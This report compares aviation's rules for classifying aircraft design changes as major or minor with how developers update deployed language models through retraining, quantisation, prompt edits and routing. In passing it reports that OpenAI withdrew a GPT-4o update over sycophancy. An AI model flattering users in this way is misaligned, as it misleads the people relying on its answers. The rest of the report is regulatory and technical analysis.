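# Classifying frontier model updates with aviation's major and minor change criteria

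## How aircraft designs are approved and how deployed models are updated

Aviation regulators classify changes to an approved aircraft design as minor or major, and the class determines what the manufacturer must show before the changed aircraft may fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) define the two classes almost identically. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, also need to classify changes but have no agreed way to do it. They update models that millions of people are already using, sometimes by retraining the model and sometimes by editing a sentence of its instructions, and often keep the same product name. Developers have reversed a few of these changes because they went badly. Whether the aviation criteria could help depends on what regulators approve in an aircraft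 design and what developers change in a model update.

### What a regulator approves

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of a design for an aircraft, an engine or a propeller. The company that holds it is called the design holder. The certificate covers only the design, so each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, and the factory needs a production approval. Under US federal regulations (eCFR, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*), a type certificate lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date.

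The type certificate includes the type design, the operating limitations, a data sheet, the regulations with which the FAA recorded compliance, and any further conditions on the product. The type design consists of drawings and specifications, information on the dimensions, materials and processes that give the structure its strength, and the limits that maintenance must respect. It also includes any other data needed to judge the airworthiness of later products of the same type "by comparison". The European-style text in *21.A.31 Type design*, from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, has the same provision. The rules therefore treat the type design from the start as a baseline for assessing later aircraft.

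The certification basis is the list of requirements that a particular design has to meet, which EASA's *From idea to the sky* describes as "the set of rules that will apply". EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications* ties the list to the specifications in effect on the date of application, and the US rule is much the same. If a design has a novel feature that the ordinary rules do not cover, the regulator adds special conditions for it. In the US, an application for an airliner stays valid for five years, and an applicant who needs longer may have to accept newer rules. Similar airliners may therefore have met different requirements.

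The applicant then has to show that the design meets each requirement, using methods the regulator has already accepted. EASA's *Aircraft certification* mentions analysis, simulation, flight tests, and ground tests such as bird strikes on the structure. According to FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the FAA establishes the certification basis, while the applicant supplies the engineering data and runs extensive tests, which the FAA checks. The US rules require at least 300 hours of reliability flying for an aircraft whose turbine engines are of a type not previously used in a certificated aircraft, and at least 150 hours for most others. They also forbid any change to the test aircraft between the time the applicant shows that it matches the type design and the time the FAA receives it for testing, so that each result applies to one known configuration. For a large aircraft, EASA puts the whole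 process at five to seven years.

### Why a change raises a question of its own

An aircraft design's certificate has no expiry date, but the design keeps changing. Airlines want more range and different seats, suppliers stop making parts, and accidents expose weaknesses. The regulator's evidence all concerns the old configuration, so strictly speaking, even a changed bracket makes the aircraft that is flying slightly different from the one that was approved. Repeating a five-year programme for a bracket would be absurd, but the certificate would be worthless if it automatically covered every change the design holder made.

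EASA classifies design changes as major or minor to determine how they will be approved. A minor change, roughly one with no appreciable effect on airworthiness, goes through a much lighter process than a major one. Even a major change can usually build on the existing approval. According to the FAA, amending a type certificate typically takes three to five years, while certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine.

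The Airbus A321XLR shows what a large change can involve. Airbus proposed building a new fuel tank into the underbelly of an aircraft closely related to the already approved A321neo. EASA classed the change as major and also as significant, a further label for changes large enough that the product must generally meet the latest requirements. The existing rules did not fully cover such a tank, so EASA wrote special conditions on crash safety, fire safety and occupant protection. The run-up to certification took 900 flight test hours on three aircraft and more than 400 joint meetings of technical experts. The extra fuel also raised the take-off weight, so Airbus had to reinforce the landing gear and parts of the structure. Such effects on other parts of an aircraft are one reason the US rules on major changes, in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, require the applicant to show compliance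 for both the change and the "areas affected by the change".

A change to an aircraft's type certificate must be classified even if it involves no hardware. EASA notes in its guidance that "changes to the type certificate" can include changes to the operating limitations or to other conditions on the product, because these are part of the certificate, just as the drawings are. This broad definition is useful for language models because much of what developers change is outside the model itself.

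### What a deployed model consists of

A language model is a network of simple processing units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between them, which are numbers called weights. In the first and most expensive stage, pre-training, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. To correct something as small as a habit of speech, developers adjust the existing model instead of repeating this process.

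Users interact with more than a model's weights. The same report distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other components. One of the most influential components is the system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes how the Claude apps use one to provide up-to-date information and encourage certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises this prompt periodically, but the revisions do not apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. The same weights may therefore produce different behaviour in the apps and through the API.

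A deployed model may also come with safety filters, which detect and block harmful inputs or outputs, and tools, such as a web browser or a memory, that let it do more than write text. It runs on serving software, the code and hardware settings that determine the numerical precision of the arithmetic, the sampling (how the software picks each next word from the probabilities that the model computes) and the routing of each request to a machine or a model. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, according to the software news site InfoQ (2025), so the same model is in practice three installations that should give equivalent answers.

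### How developers change a deployed model

In this report, an update is any change the developer makes to the system that answers users under an existing model name. A model released under a new name is a new product. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 under its own identifier. Customers could see from the name that the model was different, which they can't do with an update.

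Some updates retrain the model. In supervised fine-tuning the developer collects examples of good answers and continues training on them, and the training procedure shifts the weights so that similar answers become more probable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company uses ideal responses written by humans or by existing models. After that comes reinforcement learning, which needs no model answer to copy:

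1. The developer gives the model a prompt and has it write responses.
2. Reward signals rate each response, for example on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and on whether users like it.
3. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

The result depends on how much each signal counts relative to the others. If the developer combines the ratings in a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ, each r is one signal's rating and each w is its importance. People choose the w's, which are separate from the network's weights. Adding another term reduces the relative influence of all the existing ones even if their w's stay the same, so a developer can weaken a safeguard unintentionally.

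OpenAI often tests many such adjustments independently, then combines them into a single updated model and evaluates it for launch. Within about a year of launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT, the company released five major updates to the model, all under the same name. The update it withdrew in April 2025 combined several changes.

Retraining produces a new set of weights. To put them into service, the developer performs a weight swap, replacing the trained parameters behind a model name with the new set. The new set may be a lightly tuned version of the old one or an entirely different model, and the name does not indicate which. A rollback restores the earlier weights, so it is possible only if the developer has kept them.

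Compression to lower precision is hard to classify. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, and storing it in 8 or 4 makes the model cheaper and faster to run. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values and four bits only 16, so the software has to round the weights. The developer uses no new training or data and intends no change in behaviour. But rounding changes the stored weights, and small errors can pass from layer to layer until they change which of two almost equally likely words the model produces. A developer can also leave the stored weights alone and do only the arithmetic at lower precision, with similar effects.

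The remaining kinds of update, which change prompts, routing, filters, tools or default settings, leave the weights untouched. A prompt edit changes a few lines of text and can take effect at the next conversation. A routing change alters which machine or model receives a request, so a user may get answers from different weights although the developer has modified none. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort (how long the model works on a problem before answering) from high to medium in its programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a spell of user complaints to this and two other changes, including an added instruction to keep answers short. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model weights were not affected, so a classification based only on whether the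 weights changed would have missed all three.

### An approval to change from

When a design holder changes an aircraft, a regulator has already found that the unchanged aircraft meets a known list of requirements. Most frontier models have no such finding, and translating terms between the two fields does not remove that difference. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes to regulate frontier AI largely on the FAA's pattern. A regulator would draw up a certification basis for each large model during training, and the developer could not release the model until experiments had shown that it met every item. The proposal observed that in the United States in 2024, any testing before release was voluntary. Governments have since begun to place duties on developers, but these fall far short of requiring a type certificate. Outsiders often lack even the equivalent of an aircraft's design drawings. The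 *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models.

A developer does have a baseline, the recorded version of a model and its settings, against which it can compare an update. The comparison can show how the two versions differ, which is half of what aviation rules require. The other half is establishing that the new version still meets the requirements, but nobody has agreed on requirements for models. Developers would need a substitute for airworthiness before "no appreciable effect" on it could mean much.

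Classifying updates seems useful even when no approval is required, because a developer can attach its own consequences to each class. Anthropic did something similar after the complaints of 2026. It committed to running a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to a broader set, a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that "could trade off against intelligence". This is a rudimentary classification rule that protects one characteristic, intelligence. It shares a difficulty with aviation's rule: somebody must classify a change before the evaluations have run, and the class determines how much evidence is gathered. The question is therefore whether a test written for aircraft can identify in advance which updates need fresh scrutiny.

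## What makes a design change minor: the "no appreciable effect" test

Section 21.93(a) of the US federal regulations (eCFR) defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect on the weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics" and none on "other characteristics affecting the airworthiness of the product". Every other change is major. The European counterpart, point 21.A.91, which EASA publishes with its own guidance, has the same structure and a slightly longer list of characteristics.

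| Characteristic | US, 21.93(a) | EU, 21.A.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight (in the EU, mass) | Yes | Yes |
| Balance | Yes | Yes |
| Structural strength | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability | Yes | Yes |
| Operational characteristics | Yes | Yes |
| Operational suitability data | No | Yes |
| Other characteristics affecting airworthiness | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental characteristics | No, separate labels apply | Yes |

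Operational suitability data is the European term for material people need to operate the aircraft. It includes training requirements for pilots and cabin crew, and the list of equipment that may be out of order at departure. The FAA classifies environmental effects separately. For most aircraft, a voluntary change that may increase noise is an "acoustical change" as well as a minor or major one, and similar labels exist for emissions and fuel efficiency. A change can therefore be minor under FAA rules and still be subject to the noise rules, whereas in Europe an appreciable increase in noise makes the change major.

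Both lists describe the aircraft rather than the work done on it, so a change is classified by how the aircraft differs afterwards, regardless of how many parts the engineers replaced. The word "effect" covers improvements as well as harm, so a change that makes a wing appreciably stronger is as major as one that weakens it.

### Only "minor" has a definition

EASA calls the "no appreciable effect" test "a negative definition". A change is major unless someone can say that it has no appreciable effect on any listed characteristic, or on any other that affects airworthiness. If a new technology affects an aircraft in a way the rule-writers didn't foresee, the change is major by default.

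American maintenance rules take the opposite approach to repairs and alterations of individual aircraft, defining "major" in detail and treating the rest as minor. The Aeronautical Repair Station Association, a trade body for maintenance companies, explains in *Major/Minor* that the purpose of the evaluation is to rule out "major", so that the work "defaults to minor". Under 21.93, by contrast, a company has to rule out every appreciable effect for a change to count as minor. In 1942, US regulators defined minor alterations and called all others major, but within ten years they had reversed this.

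The choice of default matters most when people know little about a change, because the default then determines whether the change gets a light review (minor) or a thorough one (major).

### What "appreciable" means

Almost any change alters an aircraft's weight by some amount, so without the word "appreciable" almost every change would be major. Neither definition gives a threshold. An FAA advisory group of airlines, manufacturers and regulators spent more than six years on the same word in the maintenance rules. Its 2001 report, in the FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Clarification of Major/Minor Repairs or Alterations Working Group*, began with the dictionary definition of "appreciable", which is possible to estimate, measure or perceive. This definition didn't help, because modern instruments can measure nearly anything. Canada's rules instead referred to "other than a negligible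 effect", but the group found that a thesaurus gave "inappreciable" as a synonym for "negligible".

The group concluded that any wording would require judgement at some point, and that this was "not a defect, but a necessity". It nevertheless recommended changing "appreciably" to "significantly". It also reported that the FAA believed industry classed too few repairs and alterations as major, while industry believed FAA inspectors classed too many that way. The same provision had drawn complaints as early as 1941, when an official wrote that "no regulation affecting civil aeronautics has caused so many inconveniences, delays and confusions".

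### EASA's seven conditions

EASA has tried to make the judgement more predictable without setting a threshold. In paragraph 3.4 of its guidance, GM 21.A.91, it lists seven conditions and advises that a change is major if it meets any of them. The list is not exhaustive. The UK CAA's *GM 21.A.91 Classification of changes to a type certificate (TC)* contains the same seven. The cases below are hypothetical.

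- (a) The change requires an adjustment to the certification basis, such as a special condition. The new fuel tank of the A321XLR did. Choosing to meet newer specifications does not count.
- (b) The applicant proposes a new interpretation of a specification, one that EASA has neither published nor agreed to. A company might argue, for example, that a rule about cabin doors does not apply to its folding screen.
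- (c) The applicant wants to show compliance by a method that EASA has not previously accepted for that kind of change. A seat manufacturer might want to use a computer simulation where EASA had accepted only physical crash tests.
- (d) The change needs a considerable amount of new data, or a considerable re-examination of the old data. A new cabin layout does if the company has to reassess whether passengers could get out in an emergency.
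- (e) The change alters the airworthiness limitations, such as the permitted life of a part, or the operating limitations, such as the maximum take-off weight.
- (f) An airworthiness directive, which is a regulator's binding order to correct an unsafe condition, makes the change mandatory, or the change is what finally satisfies such a directive. A redesigned bracket that replaces one prone to cracking could fall under this condition.
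- (g) The change introduces or affects a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, the two worst grades of failure condition. A helicopter's rotor controls are an example.

These conditions all concern the evidence for a change, not its size. The untried simulation would make the seat manufacturer's change major even if the new seat were almost identical to the old one. The likely reason is that a company can safely check its own work when it uses an accepted method, but someone else should examine a new method. The condition on new methods would matter a lot for AI models, because developers and regulators have few agreed methods for showing that a model is safe.

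The condition on limitations has a parallel in Canadian military guidance. The Government of Canada's *Design Change Categorization* treats a change in an aircraft's role as a possible design change, because the original requirements were based on a particular kind of use. Flying further over water, or for longer in icing conditions, may take the aircraft outside what those requirements covered.

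A directive can make a change major even though the change improves safety. But if a company classed the change as minor and got it approved before EASA decided to issue the directive, it normally stays minor. EASA and the company can also agree to treat a simple mandatory fix as minor, since EASA is already involved in it. The class therefore depends partly on how much attention the regulator is already giving the problem.

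One of the severity grades for failures is also called "major", and it ranks just below hazardous. A failure of that grade does not automatically make a design change major. For many aircraft systems, EASA also looks for another factor, such as an untried way of showing compliance, a new type of function, or a change to the displays, controls or procedures that pilots use. EASA has additional criteria for software.

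Under EASA's more detailed guidance, classification also depends on whether a change is for better or worse, a distinction missing from the basic definition. Many of the guidance's examples of major changes "adversely affect" something, such as handling or resistance to fatigue. A company revising the list of equipment allowed to be out of order can generally treat a stricter list as minor, but extending the list to a new type of operation, such as long flights in twin-engine aircraft, is major.

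The same approach applies to documents. Correcting the spelling in the operational data, clarifying a sentence or translating the flight manual is minor. Changing a limit in the flight manual is also minor if the new figure stays within limits EASA has already certified. The amount of text changed doesn't decide the classification, since a long rewrite that keeps the intent can be minor and replacing one number can be major.

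### Noise has a number

For noise, EASA does set a threshold. It counts an effect as appreciable if it exceeds the criteria for a "no-acoustical change" set by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. For aeroplanes there are two figures, both in decibels (dB):

- If the company keeps no running total of its changes, the certified noise level may change by up to 0.10 dB at any measuring point.
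- If the company has an approved procedure for keeping a running total, the sum may reach 0.30 dB at any measuring point.

ICAO regards differences this small as acoustically insignificant. Companies must track them to two decimal places and may not round, so a total of 0.31 dB exceeds the 0.30 dB limit and counts as an acoustical change. If each of a company's changes adds 0.08 dB, the first three total 0.24 dB, which is acceptable, but a fourth brings the total to 0.32 dB. The company must then show compliance with the noise standard, and it may not calculate the new certified level by adding up the increments.

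The counting rules make the total hard to manipulate. An increase counts no matter how few aircraft in service receive the change, but a decrease counts only if the company will apply the change to every aircraft in service and build it into new ones. An improvement to part of the fleet therefore cannot offset an increase elsewhere.

A single no-acoustical change to a helicopter may increase its noise by up to 0.30 dB. The baseline for comparison must be a helicopter whose noise the company measured in flight tests, so a version approved as a no-acoustical change cannot be the baseline for the next change. Otherwise, a company could make ten changes of 0.30 dB each and end up with a helicopter 3 dB louder than the one it tested.

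A numerical limit works for noise because engineers can measure noise with a fixed procedure at fixed points and compare the results before and after a change. Airworthiness has no single measure like this, because no common scale combines measurable characteristics such as weight and strength with reliability and handling, and the catch-all phrase also covers unnamed characteristics. Regulators could set a limit for each measurable characteristic, but they would still need judgement for the rest.

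### What follows from each class

In the United States, section 21.95 allows a company to get a minor change approved by "a method acceptable to the FAA" before it sends the agency any data. For a major change, section 21.97 requires the applicant to provide the data, show the FAA how it established compliance and certify in writing that it has complied. A minor change must also meet the airworthiness requirements, as the FAA points out in its draft policy *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information* (2023). The two processes differ in when the FAA sees the evidence and how closely it examines it.

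The European rules are more explicit. Under point 21.A.95, EASA or a design company using privileges EASA has granted can approve a minor change only after someone has shown that the change and the areas it affects comply with the existing certification basis, and only if nobody has identified a feature that may make the aircraft unsafe. The company must record its justifications, for which a single document may be enough. A company that approves its own minor change keeps the data on file and gives it to EASA on request.

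A major change follows point 21.A.97 and needs a fuller plan. The applicant proposes a certification basis, the methods it will use to show compliance, and a schedule. The certification basis may include newer requirements if the change is significant. The applicant must also estimate how likely a failure to comply is to go unnoticed and how much harm that could do, and it uses this estimate to propose how much of the work EASA should check. For both major and minor changes, the approval covers only the specific configurations the applicant examined.

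Companies have to classify a change before they apply for approval. EASA's guidance advises them to record their reasons and to consult the agency when in doubt. If a strict reading of the seven conditions makes a change major, the company can argue for a lower class, but EASA takes responsibility for any reclassification, so the company should not lower the class on its own.

### The FAA's attempt at a procedure

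In 2009 the FAA published a draft advisory circular, a guidance document numbered 21.93-1, that would have replaced much of this judgement with a procedure. A copy with trade associations' proposed edits survives as the FAA's *Determining the Classification of a Change to Type Design*. The method had five steps:

1. Describe the affected system before and after the change, including its function, its connections to other systems and its physical installation.
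2. List every difference, however subtle.
3. Work out what hazards each difference could create, both alone and in combination with the others.
4. Trace each hazard to the event it could cause, and grade that event from level 1, with little or no effect on safe flight, to level 5, which prevents continued safe operation.
5. Class the change as minor at levels 1 and 2 and as major at levels 4 and 5. Level 3 is borderline and may require consultation with the FAA.

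The third step was a useful addition to the regulation. In the FAA's example, an engineer changes both the current a wire carries and its route. Neither change matters alone, but together they can be dangerous if the new route passes close to the fuel system.

Trade associations objected to the grading. A new type of wire in the fuel system would score high because a failure there could ignite the tank, while the same wire in the entertainment system would normally score low. ARSA (2009) argued that the FAA was grading the original design rather than the effect of the change, as the regulation requires. Replacing a fuel-system wire with a thicker one in the same insulation would automatically be major, even if the thicker wire made no difference to safety. The Aviation Suppliers Association's *Comments on the Draft Advisory Circular* (2009) gave the extreme example of a replacement part identical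 to the original. If the part's failure could bring down the aircraft, the procedure would class the swap as major even though nothing physical had changed.

The objection is strong as a reading of 21.93, because the regulation concerns the effect of a change and does not mention how critical the part is. But there is a good practical reason to consider both, because wrongly believing that a change has no effect is far more dangerous in a fuel system than in an entertainment system. EASA gives this reason a good deal of weight. For many aircraft systems, it advises that a change is major whenever the failure effect is hazardous or catastrophic, which is close to the rule the American associations opposed.

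The FAA's draft also tried to define "appreciable". As the Aviation Suppliers Association quoted it, an effect was appreciable if the change would "invalidate previous compliance" with certain airworthiness standards. The association called this circular and preferred "a significant effect", as distinct from "some effect" or none, but "significant" is also undefined. The FAA's definition would at least have tied the word to the certification basis. However, a company would need to know whether its old evidence still holds before it could decide how thoroughly to check that evidence.

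### Whether anyone has to classify

The most basic dispute was over whether companies had to classify their changes at all. In its draft, the FAA told applicants that "you must classify the change as minor or major", according to AIN's *FAA Seeks Analysis of Major/Minor STC Changes* (2009). The Modification and Replacement Parts Association (MARPA), which represents makers of replacement parts, replied that 21.93 imposes no such duty. MARPA complained in *New Proposed Standards for Distinguishing Major / Minor Changes in Type Design* that its members would have to formally analyse even parts made under licence from the original manufacturer, where the answer was obvious.

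The Aviation Suppliers Association made the legal case in more detail. It argued that a company that makes a minor change without ever confirming that it is minor has broken no rule, even if critics might call the company "compliant by luck". If the FAA disagrees with a classification, it must prove the company wrong, and the association cited rulings from 1987 and 2002 in which the FAA had failed to do so. The two associations' objections were not independent, since the same lawyer, Jason Dickstein, wrote both. Both associations also represented businesses that would have had to pay for the extra analysis.

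The regulation's wording allows their reading, because section 21.93 provides that changes "are classified as minor and major" without naming who must classify them. The European rules, in points 21.A.95 and 21.A.97, require either EASA or an approved design organisation to classify each change.

The FAA withdrew the draft to rewrite it, according to AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010). It returned to the subject in 2023, after Congress had ordered manufacturers of large airliners to disclose "safety critical information", such as details of systems that can move the controls without a command from the pilots. The FAA's *Draft Policy Statement Regarding Classification of Type Design Changes* (2023) reasons that all such information relates to airworthiness, so a change that would materially alter it cannot be minor. The draft also says that a certificate holder proposing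 a change "must determine the proper classification", a duty that the associations had denied in 2009. The FAA finalised the policy late in 2023, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Makes Progress On Required Certification Changes*. The draft covered only large transport aeroplanes and said it had no legal force of its own, and the definition in section 21.93(a) still has the wording that the associations relied on in 2009.

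## How aviation classifies software changes and retrained networks

Much of the definition of a minor change doesn't help classify software changes, because they don't affect an aircraft's weight, balance or structural strength. EASA's guidance therefore has separate criteria for software, which take into account how serious a failure could be and what kind of change the programmers made. These criteria are aviation's closest equivalent to a rule for updating a language model, and regulators are now extending the same framework to aircraft systems that contain neural networks.

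### Software levels

How a software change is classified depends partly on the software's level. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, defines five levels according to the worst failure condition that the software could cause or contribute to. The American standards body RTCA publishes DO-178C, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the equivalent ED-12C.

| Level | Failure condition | Typical meaning |
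|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft |
| B | Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious injury or death for a few people aboard |
| C | Major | A significant loss of safety margin or a significant increase in the crew's workload |
| D | Minor | A slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew |
| E | None | No effect on safety |

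According to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a guidance document numbered AC 20-115D, a safety assessment of the whole system determines the software level, so programmers cannot lower it by pointing to the quality of their code. The level sets how much evidence the company must produce. Zietsman explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) that at Level A, engineers must be able to trace every system requirement through two layers of software requirements to the source code and the tests, and back again. Code that traces to no requirement counts against the company even if it works perfectly. At Level D, the source code is not part of the type design data.

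A level describes the function the software performs, however small a later change may be. The trade associations that opposed the FAA's 2009 draft objected to grading changes by this kind of measure. EASA's software rule partly meets their objection because it considers both the severity of failure and the nature of the change.

### EASA's rule for changed code

Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 covers software developed under DO-178C. EASA advises that a change to such software is major if the failure effect is catastrophic, hazardous or major and at least one of these conditions holds:

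- The change alters the executable code of Level A or Level B software, unless all it does is give a parameter a different value from the range that the company verified for the previous certified version.
- The company moves the software up to Level A, B or C, or down from one of them.
- The executable code of Level C software is "deeply changed", for example because programmers have re-engineered it for a new processor.

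Executable code means the machine instructions that run on the aircraft. Rewriting a comment in the source code does not alter them, but compiling the same source with different settings can. A change of level counts even if every instruction stays the same. When a company downgrades software, for instance, it is claiming that failure would matter less than it had assumed, and it has to provide less evidence. "Deeply" has no definition, so it is as open to argument as "appreciable". EASA also advises companies that used other development standards to follow the same principles.

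A hypothetical yaw damper shows how the parameter exception works. The damper moves the rudder to stop an aircraft's nose swinging from side to side. Its software is Level B and computes the rudder movement as d = k × r, where r is the measured rate of swing and k is a fixed number called the gain. The company certified the aircraft with k = 1.0 and verified its behaviour for every gain from 0.8 to 1.2.

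If the company now sets k to 1.1, it has varied one parameter within the verified range, and the exception applies. If the programmers instead add an instruction to use 1.1 above 300 knots and 1.0 below, the gain stays within the verified range, but the software makes a new decision, and the earlier tests did not cover switching the gain in flight. The exception does not apply, so the change is major. Setting k to 1.3 would also be major, although it alters only one number.

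A change that qualifies for the parameter exception may still be major for another reason. EASA's examples of major changes include gain adjustments that adversely affect an aircraft's handling. Under its general advice for systems, any change is major where the failure effect is catastrophic or hazardous, with no exception for parameters. If "failure effect" means the worst thing the whole system could do, the exception would almost never apply, since Level A and B software could by definition cause such failures. The two provisions are more consistent if the phrase refers to what could go wrong with the changed function, but EASA does not state this explicitly.

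The FAA once gave similar examples. The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003) listed four software changes that might be minor in systems approved under older standards:

- a new gain within the band originally tested and approved
- a different format for maintenance information
- an additional output interface
- a different choice from a set of options that the company had already verified

The order did not allow the matter to be decided by counting lines of code. It also ruled out this treatment for systems that had caused problems in service or that operators now used differently. The FAA cancelled the order in 2018 and replaced it with a new version, according to the order's catalogue entry, *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003).

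Under DO-178C, engineers can keep adjustable values in files separate from the code, called parameter data items. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) singles out configuration data that activate or deactivate functions, since changing a single 0 to a 1 can switch on a function pilots have never used. Machine-learning engineers also call a network's weights parameters, but the name alone does not bring weights under EASA's exception.

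### Displays, new functions and new connections

For systems with a failure effect of "major", altering the pilots' displays, controls or approved procedures is enough to make a change major. Swapping the colours of two warning symbols might require editing only a few bytes, but it would still change the pilot interface. Adding a new type of function also makes a change major. EASA's examples include satellite navigation as the primary means of navigation, collision avoidance, and equipment that predicts sudden shifts in the wind.

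EASA has separate guidance for changes that could allow unauthorized electronic access to an aircraft's systems. These changes are major if the company has identified an unsafe condition that could result and needs to guard against it. Engineers divide a large aircraft's computers into separate domains for aircraft control, the airline's information services, and passengers' information and entertainment. Examples of major changes include adding a link between a more closed domain and a more open one, altering a security control between them, and introducing a service with a weakness that attackers could exploit. Such a service can be as small as a program that listens for messages on a network port.

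The exception is a new one-way link from a closed domain to an open one, as long as the company has verified that no known form of deliberate interference can reverse it. For example, an entertainment screen may receive the aircraft's position but must not be able to send anything back.

### Change impact analysis

Whatever the class of a software change, the company also has to decide how much testing to repeat. It does this with a change impact analysis. Under AC 20-115D, a company modifying previously approved software follows three steps:

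1. It identifies the changes and analyses how far they extend, what they affect, and what verification would show that the software still performs its intended function and meets the rules.
2. It carries out that verification.
3. It summarises the results in its certification documents.

The FAA's best practices recommend starting from the released baseline and listing the problems to correct and the functions to add. The analysis then covers changes to the software level, development tools, processor, configuration data, interfaces and code. It also covers unchanged parts of the software that the change may affect.

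Engineers do this by tracing the connections between parts of the software. Suppose they change the routine that calculates the weight of the remaining fuel. Another routine uses the result to calculate the aircraft's balance, which a display shows to the pilots, so engineers need to check both. The cabin lighting doesn't use the result, but if it shares a processor with the fuel routine, a slower fuel calculation could delay it. The 2003 order gave some figures for when such effects could harm safety, such as when less than 5 per cent of memory or less than 10 per cent of processing time is left to spare. Software that the analysis found to be unchanged and unaffected could keep its earlier approval.

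The order also let companies use the analysis to justify classifying a change as minor, and the analysis could be less rigorous for simple, uncritical systems than for complex, critical ones. EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013), a proposed memorandum, kept a section on this use. The practice makes it much easier to classify a change before the evidence is available, because tracing connections through design documents takes much less work than repeating the tests. But tracing only works if the software consists of parts whose connections the engineers know.

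### Why neural networks do not fit

Neural networks don't have such parts. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers at aerospace companies, describe how this makes testing difficult. Engineers normally check that their tests run all of the code. In a neural network, every unit contributes to every answer, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage, which makes the measurement almost useless. Engineers also cannot trace an individual weight back to a requirement. Impact analysis is difficult too, because retraining can alter every weight, leaving no part of the network clearly unaffected.

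Zietsman attributes some of the problem to randomness, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. This makes it hard to repeat tests on a chatbot, whose serving software samples each word. Randomness matters much less for a network that classifies camera images. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that such a network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. The deeper problem is that the network's behaviour comes from patterns in its training data, and nobody wrote that behaviour down as requirements.

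The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is trained and then frozen, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. Under the FAA's 2024 roadmap, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise, initial approvals will cover only learned systems. Most deployed language models are learned systems, because their weights stay fixed between updates.

One network has already gone through part of the FAA's process. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built a small network that recommends cruising altitudes and replaces a slower conventional algorithm. The company chose a Level D function, in which the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and test results. The company and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would show compliance.

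EASA has started by writing general guidance in a series of concept papers. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will initially accept only networks that developers have trained offline on labelled examples and that contain no Level A or B items. A company also cannot claim a lower level for a network on the grounds that it is only a small part of a larger system.

Several of EASA's expectations affect later updates. The company must document how it produced each version of the model, from the raw data to the final training run. It must show that converting the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer does not degrade its behaviour, and this would also apply to rounding the weights to save memory. If the company changes that computer or the development environment, it must analyse the impact to determine which parts of the assurance work to reassess. The earlier certification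 does not carry over automatically, even if the company has not retrained the network.

### The state of the rules in late 2026

These expectations are not yet binding rules for AI. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and says it responds to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, whether it learns from labelled examples (supervised learning) or unlabelled ones (unsupervised learning). Comments closed in March 2026. EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A planned second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

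In June 2026, EASA extended its guidance with a new issue of the concept paper, adding reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent during the operation. The earlier guidance did not cover reinforcement learning, one of the main methods developers use to update chatbots.

The industry standard for airborne machine learning is late. EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it, and they plan to publish it as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A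 study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027, along with other supporting documents.

According to Zietsman, the draft replaces some of DO-178C's central ideas. Instead of tracing code to requirements, engineers would trace a model to its data and training. They would also specify the conditions the system must handle and set statistical limits on its performance. Zietsman favors focusing instead on the quality of the documents that govern AI, including system prompts, and promotes a framework for assessing them.

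### Whether retraining is a design change

Installing a retrained network is a design change under the existing rules. The software installed in an aircraft is part of what the regulator approved, and replacing the weights changes that software, even if the network's structure and purpose stay the same, so the company must get the change approved. EASA's examples of major changes don't include retraining, so it has to be classified using the general criteria.

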